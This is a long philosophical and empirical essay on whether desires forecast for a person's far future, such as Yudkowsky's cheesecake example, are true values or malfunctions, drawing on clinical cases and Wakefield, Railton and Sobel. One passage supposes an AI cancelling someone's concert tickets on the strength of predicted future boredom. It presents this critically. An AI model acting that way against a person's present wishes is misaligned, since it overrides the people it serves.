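What people care about changes over an ordinary life, and they seem to underestimate how much. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much they had changed over the past ten years, how much they would change over the next ten, or both. They then compared answers that covered the same stretch of life, such as what 30-year-olds predicted for their thirties and what 40-year-olds reported about theirs.

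In the study of values, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism. They gave one rating for the present and another either as they would have answered ten years earlier or as they expected to answer ten years later. At every age, the predicted change was smaller than the change that people ten years older reported. The gap narrowed with age but remained among people over 50. In another study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band ten years from now, while others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years before.

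The obvious weakness of this finding is that people might exaggerate how much they have changed, in which case their predictions could be accurate. Christian Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, complained that the finding relies on participants' memories of their past selves when it needs data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues did check this for personality, using a separate American survey that had measured 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the survey showed stability of 0.52. The original participants' memories implied 0.51, and their predictions implied 0.65. So the memories look about right and the predictions too optimistic about stability, although the survey used different people and a different questionnaire. Quoidbach and colleagues made no such check for values.

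The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had a different objection, according to the science writer David Berreby. Suppose that each of your five favourite things has a 30% chance of changing within ten years. Your best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, yet the chance that at least one changes is 83%. Someone who predicts no change on every item may therefore be reasoning correctly. Similarly, when rating their future values, a person who cannot tell whether security will matter more or less to them can sensibly leave the rating where it is. Quoidbach and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". The gap appeared there too, but this question did not ask about values in particular.

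If the finding holds up, people are bad at predicting their own values even ten years ahead. So if a person is confident that they could never care as much about cheesecake as a forecast predicts, their confidence is weak evidence that the forecast is wrong or that their future self is broken.

It is much harder to say how far values would move in a thousand years. Older participants reported and predicted less change than younger ones, so values might settle down after a century or two. But small changes can accumulate. If every decade halved a person's resemblance to their earlier self, about a thousandth of it would remain after a century. That is too pessimistic, since an imperfect questionnaire would show some change even in somebody who had not changed. Still, the longest study of personality, *Personality Stability from Age 14 to Age 77 Years* by Mathew Harris and colleagues (2016),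 gives some support to the idea that changes accumulate. It followed up Scots whose teachers had rated them at 14. The 174 who took part at 77 rated themselves and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. The early and late ratings were hardly related overall, though there were some signs of stability in conscientiousness and steadiness of mood. Part of the mismatch may come from different people doing the rating.

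None of this research shows whether the changes were improvements. Some will have come from learning, some from illness or medication, and some from nothing in particular. The studies measured value drift, which includes all three kinds of change.

### Isolation and monotony

An extrapolation might also put a person through centuries of monotony, especially if the simulated surroundings are poor. The closest evidence comes from people who volunteered to be confined for about a year.

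In Mars-500, six men lived in a sealed mock spacecraft in Moscow for 520 days, from June 2010 to November 2011. Mathias Basner and colleagues tracked their sleep, movement and mood. The crew became less active and rested more as the mission went on. One man reported depressive symptoms, mostly mild, in 93% of the weeks. The two men who felt the most stressed and exhausted accounted for 85% of the conflicts that crew members reported. Two others had hardly any trouble throughout the mission.

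Antarctic stations hold larger groups, who cannot leave during the winter. Lawrence Palinkas and colleagues interviewed 313 people at the end of a winter there and found that about 5% met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder. Alexander Stahn and colleagues (2019) scanned the brains of nine people before and after 14 months at a German station. The dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps form new memories, had shrunk by about 7% on average. The sample was small, and cold, darkness, poor sleep and isolation all acted at once, so nobody can say which of these was responsible.

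A thousand years is about 700 times as long as Mars-500, whose crew were also carefully selected and knew when their isolation would end. Still, unlike in research on old age, aging is unlikely to explain much of what these studies found, because nobody ages much in 14 months. They show that surroundings can affect mood, and perhaps the brain itself, quite quickly. An extrapolation would therefore need a rich simulated world, or it might measure the effects of confinement instead. The crews' values may not have changed at all, since neither low mood nor a smaller dentate gyrus is a change in what someone cares about.

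### Williams and Fischer on endless life

Better surroundings might not help if the problem is the length of the life, as the English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whom an elixir of life has kept at age 42 for 300 years. She is bored and indifferent to everything, and she eventually refuses another dose and dies.

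Williams thinks this would happen to anyone. His argument relies on what he calls categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive. Wanting to finish a book or to see one's children grow up is a desire of this kind. Most people also want to be free of toothache if they are going to be alive, but this gives them no reason to stay alive. Williams argues that an endless life would be worth wanting only if the person who goes on living is clearly the same person and the life is suitably connected to the aims that make them want to survive now.

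Elina's character stays the same, so she meets the first condition. But a person with a particular character can find only so many things worth doing, and after three hundred years she has done them and her categorical desires have run out. If her character had kept changing and new desires had replaced the old ones, she might have escaped boredom. But her later life would have lost its connection with what she wanted at 42, so she would have had little reason then to look forward to it.

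This argument does not depend on ageing tissue, so if it works, it applies to emulations as well. It also describes a way the cheesecake case could arise without a malfunction. The future self has stayed interested in life by becoming someone whose aims are no longer related to the present person's. Williams gives no evidence about how long this would take, and the figure of three hundred years comes from a play.

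John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994). He agrees that people have no reason to repeat some pleasures, such as climbing a mountain only to prove that they can. Other pleasures, such as good food, sex, music, art and prayer, are repeatable, and people who enjoy them usually want them again after a while. Fischer thinks that a varied mix of these, sensibly spaced, could stay attractive for ever. He also doubts that a change of character would spoil an endless life, since people already look forward to futures in which their characters will have changed, as long as they can accept how the change happens.

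One can object that repeatable pleasures do not give the kind of reason Williams asked for, because enjoying dinner while you are alive is different from wanting to stay alive for it. But many people do seem to want to go on living partly for such pleasures. A more practical doubt is that some pleasures may be repeatable only because people forget. A favourite novel may be enjoyable to reread partly because the reader has forgotten much of it, and an emulation that forgot less might find fewer pleasures repeatable.

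Cheesecake is the kind of pleasure Fischer has in mind, and his reply makes it less odd that someone would still enjoy it after a thousand years, but does not explain why they would value it so enormously. He defends a mixture of pleasures, so a life in which one pleasure had replaced the rest would need a different defence.

### Whether centuries of boredom would be a fault

If an extrapolated person reported after six hundred years that nothing interested them any more, Williams would not assume that anything was wrong with them. He treats boredom as something close to a perception of how little one's surroundings have to offer. He adds that failing to be bored can also be a defect, since it may show that someone is not noticing or reflecting enough.

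That is persuasive for Elina if she really has used up everything she could care about, but less so for a person who would stay bored whatever happened. In *Immortality without Boredom*, Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa (2009) distinguish boredom with a particular situation from habitual boredom, a lasting inability to take an interest in anything, and argue that repetition alone need not produce the habitual kind. This suggests that a rough check is to offer the six-hundred-year-old something new of a sort they used to love. If they take an interest, their boredom was probably a response to their circumstances, and if they don't, it looks more like depression. The check is not conclusive, because their tastes might have changed for good reasons, or nothing left might be new to them in the relevant way.

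Even if boredom after centuries of life were justified and not a malfunction, it would be a bad guide to what the person wants now. Someone who has gone to concerts for six hundred years may be right that another has nothing to offer them. But if an AI predicted this and cancelled the person's tickets at forty, when they had been to only a few dozen concerts, it would be acting on boredom they do not feel.

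The future selves who value cheesecake have the opposite problem, since as far as we know they never tire of it. Their brains may have lost the ability to get bored, which protects ordinary people from fixations. Or a healthy mind may be able to enjoy cheesecake for a thousand years.

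## What makes a new desire a malfunction

Doctors sometimes face a smaller version of the cheesecake problem when a patient acquires a strong new desire and they must decide whether the patient's values have changed or the patient is ill. In some cases, doctors found a cause in the brain and could remove it, which nobody can do with a desire forecast for the year 3000.

### Gambling on Parkinson's drugs

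Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger that people need to move normally. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the brain's dopamine receptors in place of the missing dopamine. In 2000, doctors reported that some patients on dopamine treatment had become pathological gamblers. This was surprising because, as *The role of dopamine in risk taking* notes, doctors generally describe people with Parkinson's as cautious, rigid and unlikely to seek out new experiences.

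For the DOMINION study (2010), Daniel Weintraub and colleagues interviewed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada about four impulse control disorders, in which people keep giving in to harmful urges. Of these patients, 5.0% had a gambling problem, 5.7% shopped compulsively, 4.3% binged on food and 3.5% had compulsive sexual behaviour. Altogether, 13.6% had at least one disorder. The rate was 17.1% among patients taking an agonist and 6.9% among the rest.

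These figures alone don't prove that the drugs were responsible, because the researchers saw each patient only once and didn't assign the drugs at random. A manufacturer also supported the study, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues provided better evidence by following 411 patients. About 45% developed an impulse control disorder within five years, according to MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s patients may be higher than thought*. The disorders became more common with higher doses and longer use, and gradually went away after patients stopped the drug, according to The Hospitalist's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders*. Corvol's team relied on one item of a general rating scale, which may explain their high figure. Two other studies found no more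 of these problems in untreated patients than in healthy people, so the disease alone is an unlikely explanation. *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson’s disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026) still describes the same link between the drugs and the disorders.

Researchers have a plausible explanation for how the drugs cause new desires. Early Parkinson's damages the upper part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, more than the lower part, which is important for reward. A dose high enough to help the damaged part may therefore overstimulate the healthier one. In learning experiments, untreated patients learned from punishments as well as healthy people did, but less well from rewards. On an agonist, they learned too much from rewards and too little from punishments.

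Learning more from good surprises than from bad ones could create a desire to gamble. Suppose a game pays a dollar 45% of the time and costs a dollar 55% of the time, so each bet loses 10 cents on average. After every bet, a player adjusts V, their estimate of what a bet is worth in dollars, by a small fraction of the difference between the result and V. If good and bad surprises count equally, V settles near the true value, a loss of 10 cents. If good surprises count twice as much, V settles near the point where 2 × 0.45 × (1 − V) = 0.55 × (1 + V), which is about 0.24. The player then expects to gain 24 cents from each bet, even though they learned only from real wins and losses.

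This is about as clear a malfunction as medicine offers, partly because anyone can check the gambler's estimate against their bank balance. A similar fault might make someone crave cake. MDedge reported early results from DOMINION in which 5.6% of patients on agonists had binge-eating disorder, compared with 1.7% of the others. But someone who has come to love cheesecake has not necessarily misjudged anything, and no similar check could show that they love it too much.

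### The man with the tumour

In 2003, the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old schoolteacher who had begun collecting pornography obsessively and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. He had liked pornography since his teens, but said he had never before been attracted to children. A court sent him to a treatment programme, which expelled him for propositioning people there. The evening before his sentencing, he went to hospital with a headache, and a scan showed a tumour pressing on his right orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that helps people restrain themselves.

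Surgeons removed the man's tumour and his urges faded. Some months later he began secretly collecting pornography again, and another scan showed that the tumour had grown back. The urges faded after a second operation. A single recovery could have been a coincidence, or the effect of being caught, but it is hard to explain the whole sequence without the tumour.

The tumour's effect is less clear. Burns told CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior* that it might have released urges the man already had. *Pedophilia and Temporal Lobe Disturbances* similarly suggests that in two older men with damage to another part of the brain, a general rise in sexual interest may have unmasked a predisposition. If Burns's suggestion is right, the tumour damaged the man's restraint and left his desires unchanged. This matters for extrapolation because a forecast that someone will act on a desire in nine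 hundred years would not show whether the desire was new or the person had only lost the restraint that held it back.

### Four clinical signs

Four signs point to a fault in these cases. First, the urge appears after something has happened to the brain, as when a cautious person of 60 starts gambling after a change of prescription. Second, the urge gets stronger as the suspected cause does. Third, it disappears once doctors remove the cause. Fourth, the patient regards the urge as alien or wrong. The schoolteacher knew that his behaviour was unacceptable and tried to hide it, but said that pleasure overrode his restraint.

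Each sign can mislead. Onset may come long after the cause. In one study of patients on agonists, half of those who developed a disorder did so more than 23 months after starting the drug, long enough for other things to have happened to them. DOMINION did not find the relation with dose that Corvol's team found. Disowning a desire takes insight, and patients often don't report their urges because they are embarrassed, have little awareness of their own behaviour, or don't suspect the medication. Atlas of Science's *Pedophilia emerging in a 64 years old pediatrician* describes a doctor whose orbitofrontal cortex had also stopped working properly, and who did not seem to realise, when he was arrested, how serious his behaviour was.

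A desire is not a malfunction just because it fades when a drug is withdrawn. Such a reversal looks like the strongest sign of malfunction, but it shows only that the desire depends on something, and healthy desires also depend on dopamine. When doctors took one group of patients off dopamine agonists after brain surgery, their compulsions improved but their apathy got worse.

### When the signs disagree

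*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues, describes a much harder case. Their patient, a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's, had deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that deliver a steady current. Three years later he was manic, behaved chaotically and had delusions of grandeur. He ran up serious debts and was no longer competent to make decisions. When the doctors adjusted the current, his insight and judgment came back, but he could barely move and had to stay in bed. They found no setting in between that controlled his mania and also let him move adequately.

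The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, when they considered him competent. He could live in a nursing home, bedridden and sane, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. He chose the ward, and his doctors had him legally committed to it, as he wished.

Onset, dose and reversal all suggest that the mania was a malfunction. But the patient chose, with a clear mind, to bring it back. The choice let him move, so he may not have liked the mania at all. He accepted a malfunction for the sake of something he valued, so his choice can't show that the manic desires were his values. It shows that doctors can establish that a state is a malfunction without establishing that the patient would be better off without it.

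Reversal can also fail when there is little doubt about the cause. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a patient with no personal or family history of bipolar disorder who became manic after getting the electrodes. The mania continued long after the current was turned off. Presumably the stimulation had started a change that no longer depended on it. A fault that began in the third century of an extrapolated life could similarly outlast its cause by hundreds of years.

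Frontotemporal dementia, a group of diseases that destroy the front and sides of the brain, can cause disagreement about whether a new desire is a malfunction even when the desire is pleasant. In 1998 Bruce Miller and colleagues described five patients who became visual artists as their dementia developed. Other people with the disease have acquired new tastes. An Italian lawyer who used to dismiss pop music as noise began playing it at full volume. These changes are caused by a disease that kills brain cells and that doctors cannot reverse. But many of these patients enjoy what they do, and a family might well be glad of the paintings.

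Onset can be hard to interpret here too. Anne Adams, a Canadian scientist, gave up her research and took up painting in the 1980s, after a car accident badly injured her son. In 1994 she painted *Unravelling Boléro*, which turns Ravel's piece, bar by bar, into rows of coloured shapes. Several years later she began to lose her speech to a form of the disease. Her doctors suspected that it was already affecting her when she made the painting, and that regions at the back of her brain had become more active as the language regions declined. Her son's accident explains equally well why she started to paint, and both explanations could be true.

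| Case | Onset | Dose | Reversal | Disowning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling on agonists | After starting the drug, often by years | Found in some studies | Usually, over time | Varies |
| The schoolteacher's urges | In middle age, with a tumour present | Returned as the tumour regrew | Yes, twice | Yes |
| The Dutch patient's mania | Three years after surgery | Depended on the current | Yes | No, he chose the manic state for the movement it allowed |
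| New art in dementia | Sometimes before any other symptom | Unclear | Impossible | Often absent |

The drugs that cause gambling can also produce milder enthusiasms. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, 14.7% of patients reported hobbyism, a compulsive absorption in pastimes such as art, writing or the internet, and 4.2% reported pathological gambling. Both were more common among people taking agonists than among those who had never taken them. If the signs were enough to identify a malfunction, a patient's new devotion to writing poems would be as much a malfunction as a new devotion to slot machines. People who find that hard to accept need a definition that explains the difference.

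### Failure of an evolved function

The best-known candidate is Jerome Wakefield's 1992 proposal that a mental disorder is a harmful dysfunction. He defines a dysfunction as the failure of some mechanism in a person to do what natural selection shaped it to do. To count as a disorder, the failure must also harm the person by the standards of their culture. Wakefield requires both because some failures do no harm, and many harmful conditions, such as illiteracy in someone who never went to school, involve no failure.

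This account works well for gambling by patients on dopamine agonists. Brains evolved to learn from losses as well as wins, so a brain that mostly ignores losses is malfunctioning. The account also works for the schoolteacher's lost restraint. In the dementia patients who paint, the disease is certainly a harmful dysfunction, but the painting may harm nobody, so a patient could have a disorder without their love of painting being part of it.

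A desire can depart from what evolution selected without being a fault, so the condition about harm is still needed. Love of music is an example. The psychologist Steven Pinker called music "auditory cheesecake" in *How the Mind Works* (1997). He meant that people evolved tastes for ripe fruit and for the fat in nuts and meat, and later invented cheesecake, which sets off several of these tastes at once. He thinks music does the same to abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as understanding speech. On his account the love of music is a by-product of evolution with no function of its own, yet nobody thinks that a person who devotes their life to string quartets has something wrong with their brain.

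Some researchers reject Pinker's account and argue that music evolved because it helped groups to bond or parents to soothe their infants, but the argument doesn't depend on music. Natural selection can't have favoured an interest in prime numbers or Victorian novels, and people who use contraception or devote themselves to adopted children act against what their drives were selected for. If every departure from evolved function were a malfunction, much of what people care about would count as one.

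Wakefield can agree with all of this, because his definition depends on whether a mechanism has failed, and a music lover's hearing and memory work properly. An ordinary fondness for cheesecake is not a dysfunction either, since the mechanisms behind it work as they did in our ancestors. So the by-product argument refutes the cruder definition but not his. It also means that we can't dismiss the future selves' desire simply because it served no evolutionary function.

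Wakefield's definition is hard to apply at the age of 1,000, because natural selection shaped nothing specifically for an age nobody has reached. Selection is already weak in old age, as the biologist Peter Medawar argued in the early 1950s, since few individuals in the wild live long enough for their later traits to affect how many offspring they leave. A defender can reply that mechanisms don't lose their functions with age. A heart's function at 110 is still to pump blood, and a memory that can no longer store anything has failed at any age. This reply works for plain breakdowns, so a brain that broke down like this at 900 would count as dysfunctional.

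Wakefield's definition is much less help with a desire that grows too strong, such as the earlier example of a liking for cheesecake that strengthens slightly every year until it is enormous. If the function of appetite is to make food attractive roughly in proportion to its benefit, the thousand-year-old's appetite fails badly. But appetite also fails to match benefit in a supermarket full of sweets, and under Wakefield's definition that failure is due to a mismatch between an old mechanism and new surroundings, not a fault in the mechanism. Extreme age could be treated either way. It is a change inside the person, like a disease, but it also exposes a sound mechanism to conditions it never had to handle, like the supermarket. Our evolutionary history doesn't settle which comparison is right, because no ancestor's survival ever depended on how appetite works at that age.

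The philosopher Christopher Boorse defines function without that history. For him, a part of the body works normally if it contributes to survival and reproduction in the way typical for people of the same age and sex. But a person extrapolated to age one thousand has no one of the same age to be compared with. An AI could create a comparison group by extrapolating everyone to that age, but any fault they all shared would be typical and so count as healthy.

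### An abnormal cause

The cases of the gamblers and the schoolteacher suggest the simpler idea that a desire is a malfunction if it has the wrong kind of cause. A drug or a tumour seems like the wrong kind, and an argument or an experience seems like the right kind.

The definition can't count a desire as a malfunction merely because it has a physical cause, since every desire has one. Yudkowsky makes this point about moral beliefs. A person's statement about what we should care about has a physical explanation in their brain, but he thinks this "does not devalue" what they care about. Tracing the future selves' love of cheesecake to particular neurons therefore wouldn't by itself show whether that love was a fault, since an AI could do the same for their love of their children.

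The definition depends on what "abnormal" means. If it means rare, the definition rules out too much. People change direction because of a chance meeting or an unusual book, and Yudkowsky himself began thinking about models of volition after reading Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. He allows that a bird chirping at the programmers' window might change humanity's future. Over a thousand years, a person would have many experiences that nobody else had had, and almost everything they came to want would have a rare cause.

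"Abnormal" might instead mean that the cause bypasses the person's reasons, as a tumour does. This is closer to what people seem to mean, and it is roughly the standard used on Arbital for mind-altering spirals and pills. But the causes of healthy desires can bypass reasons too, as in puberty. A child who is bored by love stories can become preoccupied with romance within a few years, without being given any reason to. The change has a clear onset, it depends on hormones, and drugs that suppress those hormones can weaken it. A ten-year-old might even disown the change in advance. Puberty therefore shows three of the clinical signs, and arguably all four, but people don't consider it a malfunction.

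We know that puberty is normal because nearly everyone goes through it and because it has an obvious evolved function. We would have neither kind of evidence about a change that began at age 300. An observer of the first few people to reach that age could not tell whether their brains had entered a further stage, as harmless as adolescence, or had started to fail.

Abnormal causes can also give people desires that seem more their own than the old ones did. Doctors use deep brain stimulation to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people feel driven to repeat acts such as washing their hands. If the treatment works, a patient may want to see friends and go back to work, partly because of an electrode in the brain. In *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, a Dutch paper on the ethics of the treatment, Leentjens,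 Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) observe that nearly everyone has to revise their idea of who they are at some point, for example after a divorce or the death of a partner. They think the important question is whether patients find such a change disruptive or liberating, rather than whether stimulation has changed them.

The gambling also has causes other than the drug. Most patients on agonists in DOMINION had none of the four disorders. A family history of gambling or alcohol problems raised the risk, and so did living in the United States rather than Canada. In another study, researchers estimated that genetic differences accounted for 57% of the variation in who developed these behaviours after starting treatment. A patient's gambling may therefore have come from the drug, their genes and a nearby casino together. We can call the drug the abnormal part only if we already have an idea of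 how that person's brain ought to work without it. For a patient of 60, doctors can look at how the person behaved at 55. They could not make a similar comparison for someone who had aged steadily for 1,000 years, because no single event would separate the healthy brain from the altered one.

### Harm to the person's other aims

Doctors often pay less attention to where a desire came from than to what it does to the rest of a patient's life. By this standard, a desire is a malfunction if it damages other things the person cares about. Gambling can therefore be a malfunction when writing poetry isn't, even if the same drug causes both, because a gambler may lose a house and a marriage that they still want. The pop-loving lawyer is healthy by this standard, unless his loud music harms his relationship with his family. A hobby becomes a malfunction when someone stops eating or sleeping for it.

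It also makes some sense of the Dutch patient's case. His mania damaged his finances and his judgment, while staying in bed would have meant losing his mobility and independence. He could say which was worse, and his doctors could act on his answer.

New values often harm a person's existing aims. New parents lose sleep, money, friendships and sometimes careers. Someone who joins a monastery gives up nearly everything they used to want. If harm to other aims made a desire a malfunction, conversion and parenthood would often qualify. Arguing that parents also care about the child, and that this gain outweighs the losses, doesn't solve the problem, because someone who gambles because of a dopamine agonist also cares about gambling. We can count the child as a gain and exclude the gambling only if we already know that one is a value and the other isn't.

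Applying the definition requires a list of the person's values, but an AI would be looking for malfunctions in order to draw up that list. This circularity hardly matters in medicine, because doctors and patients agree on enough of the list to get started. Hardly anyone disputes, for example, that a bankrupt gambler wanted to keep the house. But when desires are extrapolated over a thousand years, the choice of list could determine which new desires count as malfunctions.

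If the AI judges harm by what the person cares about today, a new desire is harmful when it leads the future self to neglect today's aims. By that standard, the hunter-gatherer who studies for years and becomes absorbed in the Game of Life has malfunctioned, because he no longer tries to become chief. Nearly all deep changes of mind would also count as malfunctions, so there would be little point in extrapolating anyone's desires.

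Suppose instead that the AI judges harm by what the person cares about in the year 3000. Then the more completely cheesecake has taken over, the less harm the AI will find. A future self who still loved music and their friends, but neglected both for cheesecake, would have a malfunction. If the fixation had gone on to destroy the love of music and the friendships, it would have no other aims left to damage, so it would not count as a malfunction under the definition, even though the fault would be worse.

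Wakefield's own standard is the person's culture, but a thousand-year-old might have lived in dozens of cultures, or in one where everyone loved cheesecake. Yudkowsky meets a similar difficulty in deciding how to treat people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. If each were extrapolated alone, these people might lack the complexity to want what the rest of us would call a rescue. He suspects most people would want to help them anyway, but he also imagines a thirty-second-century civilisation replying that far stranger minds exist by then, and asking who we are to judge. He leaves the question open, saying the moral answer isn't obvious.

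The cheesecake example is hard to judge partly because Yudkowsky does not mention what became of the future selves' other values. The desire would do little harm by anyone's standards if they still cared about their friends, their work and the truth, and would give up none of these for cheesecake. But if they would give up all of them for one more slice, present-day people would have good reason to be alarmed, even though the future selves would think the trade worthwhile.

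Leentjens and his colleagues could at least turn off the current and ask a man whose judgment they trusted to choose. For this reason, many philosophers would add a fourth criterion, which is whether the person approves of the desire after careful thought.

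## Whether reflective endorsement can settle the matter

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of their own desire after informed and careful thought. Under the endorsement test, a desire is a value if the person would approve of it in this way. A gambler on a dopamine agonist who sees the harm his gambling does and wishes the desire would go away does not endorse it, so it fails the test. A new parent's desire passes if, after thinking it over, the parent is glad to have it despite losing sleep, money and friends. The test distinguishes these two cases more clearly than the cause of each desire or the harm it does would.

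The test also explains why Fred's wish to kill Steve is not one of his values. The murder violates the principles Fred holds now, and he would also feel it was wrong if he had less hatred in him, so nobody has to decide which version of Fred has the final say. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely altered their own minds, they would treat Fred's case like that of the two boxes. Fred would regret the murder as predictably as he would regret picking the empty box.

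Without that agreement, the test is harder to apply. Suppose a man grew up believing that music is sinful, and wishes he did not love it. Under the test, his love of music looks like the malfunction, because he disapproves of it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why a desire about one's desires should overrule an ordinary one, since both are only desires. A defender of the test can answer that the man is not well informed, and that his disapproval would fade if he examined where it came from. That may be right, but the verdict then depends on how much he learns and how long he thinks, so different versions of him could endorse different desires.

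### The person as they are now

Present-day people are the obvious judges of whether the desire for cheesecake reflects their values, but they find it incomprehensible, so they can't make an informed decision to approve or reject it. One could treat their lack of approval as rejection, on the principle that a desire is not yours if nobody can make you understand it.

That principle would exclude too much. The hunter-gatherer could learn the rules of Conway's Game of Life with pebbles in an afternoon and still be baffled by the computer scientist's interest in it. If his bafflement settled the matter, an interest in mathematics would not count as something he could grow into, even though he might have shared it with a different upbringing.

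*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* concludes more sceptically from the same contrast that people want different things in different circumstances, and that there is no set of values they "really" want. One reader replied that the two men may differ less than they seem to. Few mathematicians want to know the fate of a random board purely for its own sake. They enjoy a puzzle or hope to be recognised for publishing the answer. A hunter-gatherer already has both motives if he likes working out where a wounded animal has gone and wants the respect of his tribe.

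This suggests looking for an older motive behind any strange new desire. Nobody can name one that would explain why the future selves value cheesecake so much. But the hunter-gatherer could not have named the motives that connect him to the Game of Life either. Only someone who understands both lives can see the connection, and present-day people don't understand the future selves' lives.

### The person who has come to want it

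The future selves understand the desire and would probably approve of it, and they might cite their centuries of thinking about it. But they did this thinking with the same brains that love cheesecake. A fault that made cheesecake seem enormously important could also have made the arguments for it seem strong and the objections petty. They would then endorse the desire after careful reflection whether or not it was a value.

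How strongly the future self's approval suggests that a desire is a value depends on how often a fault affects judgment as well as desire. Suppose, for illustration, that people would approve of 95% of the desires that are their values and 90% of those that come from malfunctions. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should then raise the chance that the desire for cheesecake is a value from 50% to only 51% after learning that the future self approved. If people approved of only 20% of the desires that come from malfunctions, the chance would rise to 83%. Nobody knows how often people with thousand-year-old brains would approve of such desires.

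Disapproval would be more informative than endorsement. On the first set of figures, if the future self wished the desire away, the chance of a malfunction would rise from 50% to 67%. This would still not be conclusive, because depression or excessive guilt can turn people against desires that had nothing wrong with them.

Carlsmith points out that people whose values have been changed can easily approve of the change. If he could brainwash somebody into caring only about paperclips, he could probably make them regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. He also imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or bad logic. Before reading it, the altruist might call it brainwashing, and afterwards would say that it had opened their eyes. Arbital's rule against arguments that hack the brain does not help, since the dispute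 is over whether the novel does that.

Another reader of *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* imagined redesigning dogs so that they no longer cared about being top dog, and thought the dogs probably wouldn't complain afterwards. Somebody else warned against confusing this lack of complaint with what the dogs would willingly have chosen. A person is better able than a dog to say in advance which changes they would accept, but only if they understand the changes.

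### Railton's ideal adviser

The present self doesn't understand cheesecake, and the later self has come to crave it, so a better judge might be someone who understands it without craving it. Philosophers had worked on theories with such a judge, called an ideal adviser, well before Yudkowsky wrote about extrapolation.

Full-information theorists want to explain how getting what you want can be bad for you. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, David Sobel (2009) gives the example of a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. Her wish is a poor guide to what would be good for her. But a theory that ignored her wishes altogether would have a different problem. Don Loeb (1995) observes in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that if what is good for someone need not be connected to what moves them, it is unclear why they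 should take an interest in it. Consulting a better-informed version of the same person seems to avoid both problems.

Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), describes how to construct an idealized version of a person. He starts with an ordinary person, A, and imagines a version of A, called A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, knows everything about A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and makes no errors in working out how to achieve a goal. Railton then asks what A+ would want himself to want if he were going to be in A's position.

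Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this. He also knows how little Lonnie will enjoy drinking clear liquids but, taking everything into account, he would want Lonnie to want them.

A+ advises A rather than simply reporting his own tastes. This answers a complaint in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that knowing more would destroy many of our wishes, because someone who already knew a film would not want to watch it. A reader replied that you can recommend a film to your earlier self without wanting to see it again. Railton similarly notes that A+, who knows everything relevant, wants no more information for himself but may want A to have more. So even if we knew that the future selves valued cheesecake hugely, we would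 not know what they wanted for us. A person who thought of nothing else at the age of 1,000 might still advise their forty-year-old self to eat as usual.

Railton also holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation. Lonnie-Plus recognises those facts but does not create them by approving, so we have some way of detecting a bad adviser. Railton describes another traveller, Tad, who is in the same condition but drinks clear liquids and feels better. If Lonnie-Plus had recommended milk, Lonnie's worsening health would have been evidence that Lonnie-Plus was a bad adviser.

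An adviser who told present-day people to fill their lives with cheesecake would soon make many of them ill, which would count against his advice in the same way. The check works less well for the future selves. Someone who has craved cheesecake for centuries might well feel better after getting some, but a heroin addict also feels better after a dose. Relief shows that a person has a need, but a malfunction could still be the source of that need.

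A+ acquires his knowledge without living for a thousand years, so he may escape faults caused by age. But Railton acknowledges that giving a person so much knowledge might disturb the psychology we wanted to learn about. He also considers whether A+ would have definite desires. Small changes in belief seem to have fairly predictable effects on what people want, so perhaps a long series of them would lead to one definite A+. This would hold only if the order of the changes didn't matter, which Railton calls a big "if".

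### Whether one adviser could know every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. Suppose an adviser has to compare a hunter-gatherer's life with a computer scientist's on behalf of someone who could lead either. If people can learn some things about a life only by living it, the adviser must live both.

In *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument and the replies to it, Gwern distinguishes two ways an adviser could experience different lives in order to compare them. He could live one after the other and remember everything. But if he hunts after a career in computing, he will not experience hunting as a man who has never heard of a city does, and he might have reached a different verdict if he had hunted first. Or he could forget each life before beginning the next. He would then experience each one properly,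 but he would judge the first as a hunter and the second as a scientist. When his memories returned, he would have two verdicts and no third standpoint from which to choose between them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's underlying point, that the limitations a theory removes from the adviser are part of what makes people able to value things as they do.

The cheesecake case fits this pattern. If the adviser remembers centuries of loving cheesecake when he judges an ordinary life, whatever happened to his judgment in those centuries will still affect his verdict. If he forgets them, his present and later selves still disagree.

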